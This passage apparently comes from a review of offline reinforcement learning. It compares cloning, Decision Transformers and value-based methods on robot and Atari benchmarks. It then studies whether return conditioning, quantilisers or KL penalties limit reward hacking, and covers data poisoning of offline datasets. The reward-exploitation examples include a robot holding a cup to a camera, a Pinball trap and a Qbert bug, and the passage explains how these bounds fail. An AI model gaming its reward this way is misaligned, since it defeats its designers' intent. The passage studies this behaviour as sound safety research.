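Omori and colleagues limit their claim to robot tasks in which the policy receives the raw state, such as joint angles and speeds. The claim doesn't cover tasks that need memory or images, such as the Atari games on which filtered cloning did badly in 2021.

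### Human demonstrations

Bhargava and colleagues found that plain cloning did best on data from people. The table shows success rates, in percent, after training on 200 demonstrations by one skilled operator. The third column is a transformer without return labels:

| Task | Cloning with a plain network | Transformer without returns | Decision Transformer | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92.7 |
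| Move a can | 95.3 | 94.6 | 96.0 | 38.0 |
| Fit a square nut on a peg | 78.7 | 52.0 | 53.3 | 5.3 |
| Pass an object between two arms | 29.3 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |

All the demonstrations earned the same return, so the return label carried no information, and the two transformers performed almost identically. The plain network did better on the harder tasks. Both transformers used a context of one step, so history can't explain this advantage, which must come from the network's architecture or training settings. Bhargava and colleagues suggest that the datasets were too small for sequence models.

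Conditioning on returns helped when the data contained failures. On the sparse-reward data from partly trained agents, the Decision Transformer moved the can in 93% of attempts, compared with 49% for the transformer without returns and 65% for plain behavior cloning.

Every method had a lower success rate when trained on demonstrations from less skilled operators, but behavior cloning still did best. With demonstrations from the least proficient group, it averaged 59.5% over the first three tasks, compared with 52.4% for the Decision Transformer and 5.8% for CQL. Even these demonstrations were good enough to imitate, but they were longer, so CQL had to propagate the value of success back over more steps.

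The table lists the tasks in order of length, and Bhargava and colleagues conclude that behavior cloning performs best on long tasks when the data are good. The later tasks are also harder in other ways, so length may not fully explain the result.

### Poor data and noisy actions

Bhargava and colleagues sorted the trajectories by return and trained on growing portions of them to separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity. With the usual rewards, CQL reached its best score with about the top 5% of the data, while the Decision Transformer needed about 20%. Adding worse trajectories sometimes hurt CQL but never the Decision Transformer. When training started from the worst trajectories in the medium-replay data, the Decision Transformer learned about a third faster than CQL.

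Doubling the size of the datasets with random behaviour hurt cloning the most. The Decision Transformer and CQL each lost less than 10% on average, but CQL's results varied widely. Its success rate fell almost to zero on the human data for lifting a cube and nearly doubled for moving a can. With random data mixed into the demonstrations, the Decision Transformer became the best method on the longer tasks.

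Another test added random noise to the actions of trained policies. Moderate noise reduced the performance of all three methods about equally when they had been trained on medium-expert data. CQL withstood stronger noise better than the other two when they had been trained on medium-replay data.

This test measures recovery from disturbances. It does not measure the tendency to credit actions for lucky outcomes, because the training data came from deterministic simulators, where luck had not inflated any of the recorded returns. Logs from a real robot arm would contain lucky successes, so the Decision Transformer's disadvantage could be larger with that data.

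CQL also did better on a simulated humanoid whose state consists of 376 numbers. It averaged 55.8, the Decision Transformer 43.2 and cloning 17.0.

### A second comparison with value-based methods

Caunhye and Jeewa (2025), in *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, added IQL and tested a four-legged simulated robot called Ant. For the sparse version, they gave the best quarter of trajectories a return of 1 and the rest 0. With four training runs per result, the scores were:

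| Data | Decision Transformer, sparse | CQL, sparse | IQL, sparse | Decision Transformer, usual rewards | CQL, usual rewards | IQL, usual rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 87.9 | 91.6 | 84.5 | 88.0 | 99.5 | 95.5 |
| Medium-replay | 66.3 | 72.0 | 42.1 | 88.1 | 93.0 | 97.5 |
| Medium-expert | 120.6 | 103.4 | 86.0 | 90.2 | 107.0 | 124.2 |
| Expert | 119.3 | 120.5 | 120.6 | 122.5 | 122.0 | 125.2 |

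With the usual rewards, IQL averages 110.6, CQL 105.4 and the Decision Transformer 97.2. With sparse rewards, the Decision Transformer averages 98.5 and CQL 96.9, and the Decision Transformer's lead comes entirely from the medium-expert data. CQL loses 8.5 points here but lost 43 in Bhargava and colleagues' test, so the loss from sparse rewards depends heavily on the task and on how the rewards are made sparse.

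The Decision Transformer did much better on the medium-expert data with sparse rewards than with the usual ones, even though sparse rewards carry less information. With the usual rewards it scored 90.2, close to its score on medium data alone. The target return may have failed to pick out the expert half of the data, which a target of 1 does easily in the sparse version. If so, a good part of the gap with IQL comes from the difficulty of choosing the right target return.

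### Harder benchmarks

Both comparisons use the 2021 Decision Transformer. Some newer versions do better, such as the one in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*. The running tasks have also become too easy to show which good methods are better. Much of the work in 2026 uses OGBench, a set of simulated tasks that includes large mazes, stacks of cubes and puzzles that a robot arm solves by pressing buttons.

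On OGBench, value-based methods usually beat behavior cloning by a wide margin. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists average success rates on five large AntMaze tasks: 11% for cloning, 53% for IQL and 81% for ReBRAC, a descendant of TD3+BC. The paper's own value-based method reached 90%. *ReBRAC-v2* (2026) reports 75% on the giant version of the maze, where IQL averages 4%.

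Imitation occasionally performs best. In *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), a cloned policy averaged 71% when steering a point through a large maze, while none of the eleven methods other than cloning exceeded 50%. Plain cloning averaged only 25%, so the form of the policy made as much difference here as learning values did.

None of these four comparisons, including one by Dong and colleagues described below, tests a Decision Transformer. Decision Transformers have trouble with stitching, so they are unlikely to score well in the mazes, but nobody has shown this under matched conditions. The OGBench results are evidence that value learning outperforms cloning, but only indirect evidence that it outperforms return conditioning.

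### More data and larger networks

Supporters of sequence models often hope that these models will improve with scale as language models have. On Atari, Bhargava and colleagues found that five times as much data raised the Decision Transformer's average score by a factor of 2.5. The gains were reliable up to 1.5 million steps. Adding layers without adding data had little effect and may have hurt performance.

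Value-based methods had a worse reputation. When Lee and colleagues trained single models to play many Atari games, larger networks did not help CQL. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues changed that in *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) with three modifications to CQL:

- They replaced the usual small image network with a ResNet, a much deeper design common in computer vision.
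- The network predicts a probability for each of many possible returns instead of a single value. Returns differ greatly between games, and fitting them all with a squared error probably lets some games interfere with others.
- A normalisation layer keeps the vector of learned features at length 1, which stabilises training.

They trained one policy on 40 games, with two sets of data. The scores are percentages of human performance, averaged over the middle half of the games:

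| Training data | Recorded play | Decision Transformer | Scaled Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth of each player's training, 400 million steps | 51 | 30.6 | 77.8 |
| All of it, 2 billion steps | 93.5 | 111.8 | 114.1 |

With good data, the two methods perform almost equally well, although the Q-learning network had 80 million parameters and the Decision Transformer 200 million. With poor data, Q-learning performs much better than the recorded play, while the Decision Transformer performs worse. One would expect this if the good moves are scattered over many mediocre games. Each main result comes from a single training run, so the small difference in the second row is uncertain, but variation between runs is unlikely to explain the large difference in the first.

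Transformers can also serve as value functions, though simply making them larger fails badly. Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *TQL*, increased such a network from 0.4 to 26 million parameters, and its average success rate on a set of OGBench cube tasks fell from 46% to 6%. The attention weights had collapsed onto a few tokens. One can measure this by the entropy of the weights,

$$H_i = -\sum_j w_{ij}\log w_{ij}.$$

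Dong and colleagues train a transformer value function with an added loss term that pushes the entropy of each layer's attention weights towards a target. Entropy is higher when attention is spread more evenly. Ten equal weights have an entropy of 2.30, while one weight of 0.91 and nine of 0.01 have an entropy of only 0.50. With the added term, performance improved by 43% from the smallest network to the largest, while earlier methods got worse by an average of 10.6%. On 25 tasks, their method averaged 40%, IQL 10% and behaviour cloning 2%. Q-Transformer, an older transformer value function, also averaged 2%, so the architecture does not help by itself.

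Long tasks limit imitation as well as value learning, even though imitation avoids bootstrapping, which is another obstacle to scaling. In the experiments with up to a billion transitions, Park and colleagues found that cloning improved substantially on some tasks when one policy chose intermediate goals and another chose actions to reach them. They attribute the improvement to the policy being simpler, because the right action depends on the layout of the whole environment when the goal is distant and on much less when it is nearby.

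### Which family suits which data

| Condition | Favoured | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Running tasks, frequent rewards | Value-based | CQL 83.6, Decision Transformer 77.5 (Bhargava and colleagues); IQL also leads on Ant (Caunhye and Jeewa) |
| Running tasks, all reward at the end | Filtered cloning or Decision Transformer | 78.2 and 75.4, with CQL at 40.8 (Omori and colleagues) |
| Mazes with rare rewards | Value-based | CQL 19.9, Decision Transformer 6.7 (Bhargava and colleagues) |
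| Successful human demonstrations | Plain cloning | Best on all eight mixtures of operators (Bhargava and colleagues) |
| Human demonstrations mixed with random behaviour | Decision Transformer | Best on longer tasks (Bhargava and colleagues) |
| Mixed data, strong noise in the actions | Value-based | CQL declined least (Bhargava and colleagues) |
| Many Atari games, weak play | Value-based | 77.8 against 30.6 (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues) |
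| Many Atari games, near-expert play | Neither | 114.1 against 111.8 (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues) |
| OGBench | Value-based over cloning in most tasks | No test of the Decision Transformer |

### Variation between training runs

The owner of a robot arm will probably deploy one trained policy, not the average of five. The spread between runs that differ only in their random seed is therefore important. The table gives the standard deviation in points, averaged over the datasets in each test:

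| Test | Decision Transformer | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, usual rewards (Bhargava and colleagues) | 1.1 | 0.5 | not tested |
| Running, reward at the end (Bhargava and colleagues) | 1.0 | 7.9 | not tested |
| Ant, usual rewards (Caunhye and Jeewa) | 4.0 | 13.1 | 7.4 |
| Ant, sparse rewards (Caunhye and Jeewa) | 4.3 | 10.4 | 13.4 |

The Decision Transformer has the smaller spread in three of the four rows. However, Omori and colleagues repeated the second test with the same settings and found a spread of 6.1 for the Decision Transformer instead of 1.0. The two groups may have calculated the spread differently, but a sixfold difference is enough reason not to rely on the smaller figure.

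Training can also be unreliable on the newer benchmarks, even when the average score is good. On one giant AntMaze task, the method from *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* averaged 19.5% over eight runs, with a standard deviation of 25.6. With a spread that large, some runs must have scored far above the average and others must have failed almost completely, so someone who trained the policy once could not know from the average which kind they had.

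### Choosing a policy without trying it

Researchers usually choose each method's settings by running candidates in the simulator. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes many published scores impossible to compare, because papers differ in how many of these trials they used and seldom report the number. It distinguishes strict offline learning, in which one policy goes straight into use, from versions that allow trials beforehand, a choice between policies after deployment, or further training.

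One study measured how the number of test episodes affects which method does best. It trained 20 policies per method with randomly chosen settings, then repeatedly drew eight of them and simulated a user who picks one after a limited number of test episodes. No method did best on all nine datasets. ReBRAC came first for at least some number of episodes on five of them, and IQL did on four. Methods that train a policy inside a learned model of the environment did worse than plain cloning on every task except running. In earlier work by Kurenkov and Kolesnikov that also counted trials, cloning beat every alternative.

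Testing policies in a few trials can even lead to a worse choice. Jackson and colleagues found "distractor" policies with a lower average return than the best ones but a higher maximum. Suppose one policy always earns 80, and three others earn 100 half the time and 30 otherwise, for an average of 65. A user who tries the reliable policy and one of the others once each will prefer the wrong one half the time. If the user tries all four once, the chance that at least one distractor scores 100 and beats the reliable policy is 87.5%. Only repeated trials of the same policy correct the mistake. On a robot, this way of choosing favours policies that sometimes perform very well and sometimes fail.

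If no trials are possible, it is hard to judge how well a policy will perform. A value function's estimates may be too high, and error on held-out data is a poor guide to performance. Return-conditioned policies have the same problem, because someone still has to set the target return. Omori and colleagues used targets of 3,600 for Hopper and 6,000 for HalfCheetah, which are meaningful only to people who already know these tasks.

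A more promising approach is to choose the settings on other tasks and then keep them fixed. *ReBRAC-v2* documents which tasks its developers used for tuning. On 40 OGBench tasks that they left out, the method averaged 74.1 and the best competitor 54.2. Sixteen of these tasks belong to categories not used in the main round of tuning, and on those it averaged 93.5 against 79.8. But it scored only 8.3 on the tasks with two cubes, where another method reached 40.1, even though ReBRAC-v2's developers had used a task of that kind for tuning. Settings that work well on most tasks can still fail on the one that matters to the user, who would only find out by testing them on it.

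### Missing observations

*Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found that an ordinary Decision Transformer copes poorly when observations go missing, as when a camera fails or a wireless connection drops out, even though its input includes the recent past. On simulated running tasks, the performance of both the Decision Transformer and an online TD3 policy came close to zero once more than 67% of observations were missing. At 67%, a new observation arrives every three steps on average.

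DeFog handles lost observations and rewards by changing the training data and the model's input. During training, it randomly hides observations and returns-to-go, replaces them with the last ones that arrived, and gives the model the age of these replacements in steps. A final training stage hides even more and updates only the parts of the model that encode this age and output actions. The policy always has access to its own past actions, and the robot keeps count of its rewards during an outage, so the return-to-go is correct again as soon as the connection is restored.

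With expert data for Walker2d, DeFog's performance barely fell when 80% of observations were missing. This shows the value of training with missing observations rather than an advantage of return conditioning, since a value-based policy with memory could train on the same incomplete data. The experiments also dropped each observation independently. At a rate of 80%, the chance that a given ten consecutive observations are all missing is about 11%, whereas a broken camera might miss a thousand in a row.

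### Tampered training data

A faulty sensor or a malicious contributor can alter the recorded states, actions or rewards in an offline dataset, and training includes no new trials to expose the problem. False rewards do not affect plain cloning. For a return-conditioned policy, one false reward changes the return-to-go at every earlier step of that trajectory. In a value-based method, the error can spread further, because bootstrapping carries it into any trajectory that passes through similar states.

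Some defences try to reduce the influence of bad records. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) weights recorded examples in imitation by how closely they resemble clean data. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024) adapts the Decision Transformer by randomly blanking parts of the embeddings during training, giving less weight to records that the model predicts badly, and gradually correcting suspicious ones. However, an accurate but unusual record can look like a false one. If the operator rescued a slipping cup only a few times, these defences might discount those examples.

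A certified defence proves a limit on the damage that up to $r$ changes to the data can cause. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates changes to whole trajectories, made during data collection, from changes to single transitions, made afterwards. Altering ten steps of one trajectory counts as one trajectory change but ten transition changes, so a guarantee against five changes would cover it only if it applied to trajectory changes.

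## Whether conditioning limits reward exploitation

A reward is often only a rough version of what its designer wants. Suppose the robot arm earns a reward of 1 whenever a camera detects a cup above the shelf. Holding the cup up to the lens would then earn as much as putting it away. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming, and a policy that maximises reward will do it if holding up the cup is easier than putting it away. A policy that imitates high-scoring records might not, because the operator never held a cup up to the lens.

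### The argument from imitation

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this case with an analogy. Adjusting an image to maximize a classifier's confidence that it shows a cat produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. A generative model given the caption "cat" produces a normal picture, because it samples from the kind of images that had such captions in its training data. By the same reasoning, a Decision Transformer given a high target return should act like a person who happened to score well. If the people in the records never knocked over a vase, the policy is unlikely to do so, even if the reward doesn't account for vases.

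The essay presents this as a sketch worth testing experimentally, not as an established result. According to the essay, the protection also depends on how the user asks for a high return. The user can request a fixed return or a percentile of the returns seen so far, or can favour higher returns exponentially. The essay's preferred option is the percentile, which makes the policy a kind of quantiliser.

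### Quantilisers

A quantiliser ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by reward and picks at random from the best fraction $q$. The distribution might describe what a person would do. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on AI safety). If $D(a)$ is the trusted probability of an action, the quantiliser's probability satisfies

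$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q},$$

because discarding everything outside the best fraction multiplies the probability of what remains by $1/q$. With $q = 1\%$, behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000 rises to at most 1 in 100, however much reward it earns. A maximiser would choose it every time if it scored highest. Average harm has the same limit. If the operator causes £2 of damage per attempt on average, a quantiliser with $q = 10\%$ causes at most £20.

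Cloning the best 10% of trajectories is approximately quantilisation with $q = 10\%$, so filtered BC inherits the bound if the clone is accurate. A return-conditioned policy has a similar one. Take a deterministic environment and a perfectly trained policy that reads the whole history $h_t$, and let $g_t$ be the remaining target. By the formula for perfect training, conditioning multiplies the probability of each action by $P_\beta(g_{t+1}\mid h_{t+1})/P_\beta(g_t\mid h_t)$. Over a trajectory that reaches the target, these factors cancel except for the first denominator:

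$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(\tau)}{p_\beta(\tau)} = \prod_t \frac{P_\beta(g_{t+1}\mid h_{t+1})}{P_\beta(g_t\mid h_t)} = \frac{1}{P_\beta(g_0\mid h_0)}.$$

Conditioning on a target return can multiply a behaviour's probability by at most one divided by the return coverage, the fraction of recorded trajectories that earned that return. The limit is 50 if one trajectory in 50 earned it, but a million if only one in a million did, which is too high to give much protection against reward exploitation. Conditioning on an ambitious target therefore loses most of the protection, because few recorded trajectories earned such a return.

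The cancellation also requires a single target for the whole episode. Suppose a policy instead picks afresh from the top half of its options at each of 20 steps. Each step can double an action's probability, so a plan with a probability of one in a million can become almost certain, even though every action in it looks ordinary. Taylor found that simple quantilisers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequences of actions by adding a penalty to the reward, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the resulting policy.

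### What the bound requires, and one test of it

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, splits true performance into the stated reward $U$ and a hidden part $I$ that the designer left out. If $I$ can only lower performance, and averages at least $-k$ in the demonstrations, then a quantiliser's expected performance is at least

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

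With $k = 0.02$ and $q = 10\%$, the hidden part subtracts at most 0.2. The guarantee fails if $I$ can also add unlimited value. Demonstrators might then do great damage half the time and great good the other half, which looks harmless on average. The quantiliser might keep only the damaging half.

The bound gives no guarantee for actions outside the demonstrations. Carey points out that, with continuous actions, it therefore doesn't cover any method that outputs a single action by maximising a weighted sum of reward and imitation, as TD3+BC does. The original Decision Transformer also outputs a single action on robot tasks, so strictly speaking the bound doesn't apply to it.

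Carey then gave agents misleading rewards in three games, with human demonstrations:

| Game | Stated reward | What the designer wanted | What the reward maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Being far to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | Leaning forward | Hop forward without falling | Leaned forward and fell |
| Video Pinball | Game score | A high score without a known trick | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

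Quantilisers had better true performance than the maximisers in all three games. A quantiliser clearly improved on plain imitation only in Hopper, with $q = 1\%$, and quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. The theory offered a guarantee only in Video Pinball. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for preferring imitation to maximisation than for selecting the top of the distribution.

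### When the records already contain the exploit

Suppose that 1% of the recorded episodes exploit the reward and that all of them score in the top 2%. Conditioning on the top 2% then makes half of the behaviour exploitative. This is exactly the maximum the quantiliser bound allows (50 times 1%), so the bound offers little protection here. Conditioning on the top 1% could make all of the behaviour exploitative. The reward can't separate the exploits from good work, so someone has to find them another way. Anyone able to tamper with the data could also plant exploits.

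The argument that conditioning limits reward exploitation assumes that the data record people behaving sensibly. But much of the data in offline benchmarks came from agents trained to maximise reward. If such an agent found an exploit, its replay data include that exploit, labelled with a high return.

### Reward maximisation with a penalty

Language-model developers have a different way to stay near trusted behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they start from a base model $\pi_0$ and maximise a learned reward minus a penalty for moving away from it:

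$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of $\log(\pi(x)/\pi_0(x))$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective gives $J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for whole trajectories of an agent.

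Kumar and colleagues' 2019 derivation for return-conditioned policies ended with the same exponential weighting, so sampling target returns with this weighting targets the same distribution as penalised maximisation, at least where outcomes aren't random. Reward exploitation therefore depends on how strongly a method favours high rewards, rather than on whether it conditions or maximises.

Unlike a quantiliser, the exponential has no fixed cap on how much it can raise a probability. Suppose an exploit has a base probability of 1 in 10,000 and $\beta = 1$. If it earns 5 more than everything else, its probability rises to 1.5%. If it earns 10 more, its probability rises to 69%, while a quantiliser with $q = 1\%$ would still limit it to 1%.

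*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail to prevent reward exploitation when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Some policies then earn arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the base model. Suppose a policy puts 1% of its probability on one outcome and otherwise copies the base model. If the base model gives that outcome a probability of one in a million, the KL divergence is about 0.08. If the probability is one in a trillion, the divergence is about 0.22. If the rarer outcome's reward is overstated by 1,000 times as much, the average error grows a thousandfold while the penalty less than triples. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed, in which case weakening the penalty can make the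 optimal policy more useful.

Results with the penalty are also mixed. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports a finding that, at the same KL divergence, an explicit penalty increases measured reward but not true reward.

### Imitating people imperfectly

All these bounds are relative to the model of the trusted behaviour, not the behaviour itself. Suppose the operator would never hold a cup up to the lens, but the model gives this a probability of 1 in 10,000. A quantiliser with $q = 1\%$ may then do it once in 100 attempts.

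Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that good imitators are especially exposed to reward exploitation in new situations. Their imitator is an idealised Bayesian that considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives shorter ones more weight. Suppose two cups arrive at once for the first time. Every hypothesis about the demonstrator has a slightly longer variant that matches it on everything so far but predicts that the demonstrator will maximise reward from this moment on. The records contain no evidence against the variant, because the new event isn't in them. If the extra clause takes 20 bits, the imitator gives such variants a total weight of at least about one in a million. A policy that starts maximising reward at that moment then incurs a total KL penalty of at most $\log(2^{20}) \approx 14$, however long it runs.

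More data helps very little, since simple events that have never happened before become rarer extremely slowly. Real networks aren't ideal Bayesians, so Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model Mixtral with a penalty for diverging from its base version. The base model rarely rules out simple behaviour, and the fine-tuned model exploited this, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but there is no practical version to test yet.

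The LessWrong essay is more hopeful about unfamiliar inputs. Image and language models respond to nonsense prompts with fairly normal-looking output, which the essay counts as weak evidence that imitators will at least behave predictably. A commenter replied that an imitator that gets closer to a vase than people ever did may behave erratically. The compounding errors seen in behaviour cloning support the commenter's view.

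### Retraining on the policy's own episodes

A policy that only imitates people can't do much better than the best of them. Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022), in *Online Decision Transformer*, get past this limit by adding an online phase. The policy now outputs a probability distribution over actions, and each round has four steps:

1. Run one episode with a high target return, sampling the actions at random from the policy.
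2. Put the episode in a buffer in place of the oldest one. The buffer starts with the best recorded trajectories.
3. Relabel the episode with the returns it actually earned.
4. Train on the buffer with the usual supervised loss, under a constraint that keeps the actions somewhat random.

After 200,000 online steps, the total score over eight running datasets had risen by 49.7 points, compared with 5.6 for IQL. Hopper medium accounted for 30.6 of the 49.7 points. The two methods ended with nearly equal totals because IQL had started higher.

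The online phase also weakens the link to the original data. The buffer held 1,000 trajectories on these tasks, so after 1,000 episodes none of the original trajectories would remain. On Hopper, the trained policy earned nearly its full return even with very low targets, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that it had concentrated on a single behavior.

Repeated conditioning approaches reward maximisation in the long run. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) treats Online Decision Transformer as a variant of upside-down reinforcement learning, which, as noted earlier, converges to optimal policies in deterministic environments. These policies are optimal for the stated reward, so if the exploit earns the most, the process converges to the exploit.

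### How fast would an exploit spread?

The safety case for the online version therefore depends on exploits spreading slowly enough for people to notice them and correct the reward. The essay and a critic in its comments disagree about whether this would happen.

The essay gives the example of a buffer of 10,000 episodes and a policy conditioned on the top 5%, or 500 episodes, one of which exploits the reward. The policy must still predict the other 499 well, so at first it should exploit the reward only about once in 500 episodes. Each new exploit then joins the top 500, so exploits grow exponentially, but slowly at first. If the policy matches the buffer exactly, it takes very roughly 2,000 more episodes before a tenth of its episodes exploit the reward, and 2,800 before half do.

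If scores have averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 15 and one episode then scores 10,000, the critic expects a model that learns from that episode to revise its estimate of the reward distribution, including the 95th percentile, and to aim for the exploit at once. The author replied that the target comes from the buffer, not from the model's estimate, and that the policy learns to imitate past episodes with that return, not to pursue the return by any means.

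This depends on how the software sets the target. If it counts episodes in the buffer, the 95th percentile stays at about 125, which supports the author's position. If it fits a normal curve to the same scores, the exploit raises the standard deviation from 15 to about 100 and the estimated 95th percentile to about 266. The exploit is then the only episode above the target, which supports the critic's position.

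The published Online Decision Transformer instead uses a fixed target of twice the expert's return, so an exploit that scored about that much could be the only training example near the target, and the slow-growth argument wouldn't apply. Zheng and colleagues also tried setting the target to a percentile of the returns in the buffer, which looks safer, but it performed worse.

The essay also suggests that half of the training data come from humans. This would keep ordinary behaviour in the dataset, but not necessarily in the part the policy imitates. In a buffer of 10,000 episodes, 500 exploits are enough to fill the top 5%, whatever the other 9,500 contain.

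The essay proposed experiments to test how quickly exploits spread. One uses a small grid world where an agent can exploit its reward function by putting a bucket on its head, and another uses a known bug in Qbert that gives unlimited points. Nobody seems to have published the results, so the question remains untested.

### The pull towards direct maximisation

Later work has moved away from pure conditioning because policies trained that way improve too slowly. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, found that Online Decision Transformer performs poorly after training on low-return data. Supervised training teaches the policy how actions vary with the target return, but improvement requires knowing how the return varies with the action. Adding TD3's value gradient, which provides this information, improved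 performance.

*Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (Luo and Zhu, 2026) drops the supervised loss from the online phase. It adapts GRPO, a method from language-model training that makes several attempts from the same starting point and raises the probability of the better ones. GRPO compares an action's new probability with its probability when the policy chose it. Relabelling breaks this comparison because it computes the probability of an action chosen under a high target as if the target had been lower. Without relabelling, the adapted method outperformed earlier online Decision Transformers.

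It keeps a KL penalty but refreshes the reference policy after every four updates, so the penalty slows changes to the policy without tying it to the recorded behaviour. The LessWrong essay had predicted that this kind of fine-tuning would close the performance gap and probably destroy the safety advantage. Higher benchmark returns confirm the prediction about performance, but they don't show whether the safety advantage was lost.

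### Quality labels in language models

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest experiment on the basic idea. It trained small language models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code, and a "good" or "bad" marker was placed before it. To generate text, the user supplies the "good" marker. This is return conditioning with two possible returns, much like the advantage label that RECAP gave robots in 2025.

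Training with labels reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Deleting low-scoring documents also worked well, but did more damage to general ability on two of the three tasks. Using labels throughout training worked better than using them only in the second half, with scores of 0.0013 and 0.0018 respectively for leaks of personal information. Another language model then searched for prompts that would provoke bad output. After ten rounds, the label-trained models did up to ten times better than ordinary ones on toxicity and personal information, but their scores were still getting worse.

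These results show that a model can learn from bad examples without reproducing them, but not that it resists exploiting the scorer, because the same scorer produced the labels and evaluated the output. Conditioning on a lenient label would also do little to amplify the scorer's mistakes. If 99% of sentences are labeled good, conditioning on "good" makes any one of them at most 1.01 times as likely, so a toxic sentence that the scorer missed stays about as rare as before. A label for the top 0.1% could make a sentence up to 1,000 times as likely.

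Korbak and colleagues also tried maximising the score with a KL penalty, but left out the results because they weren't competitive with supervised fine-tuning. So the safety argument still lacks the comparison it most needs, in which people judge whether a conditioned model or a maximising model is actually better when both have equal classifier scores.
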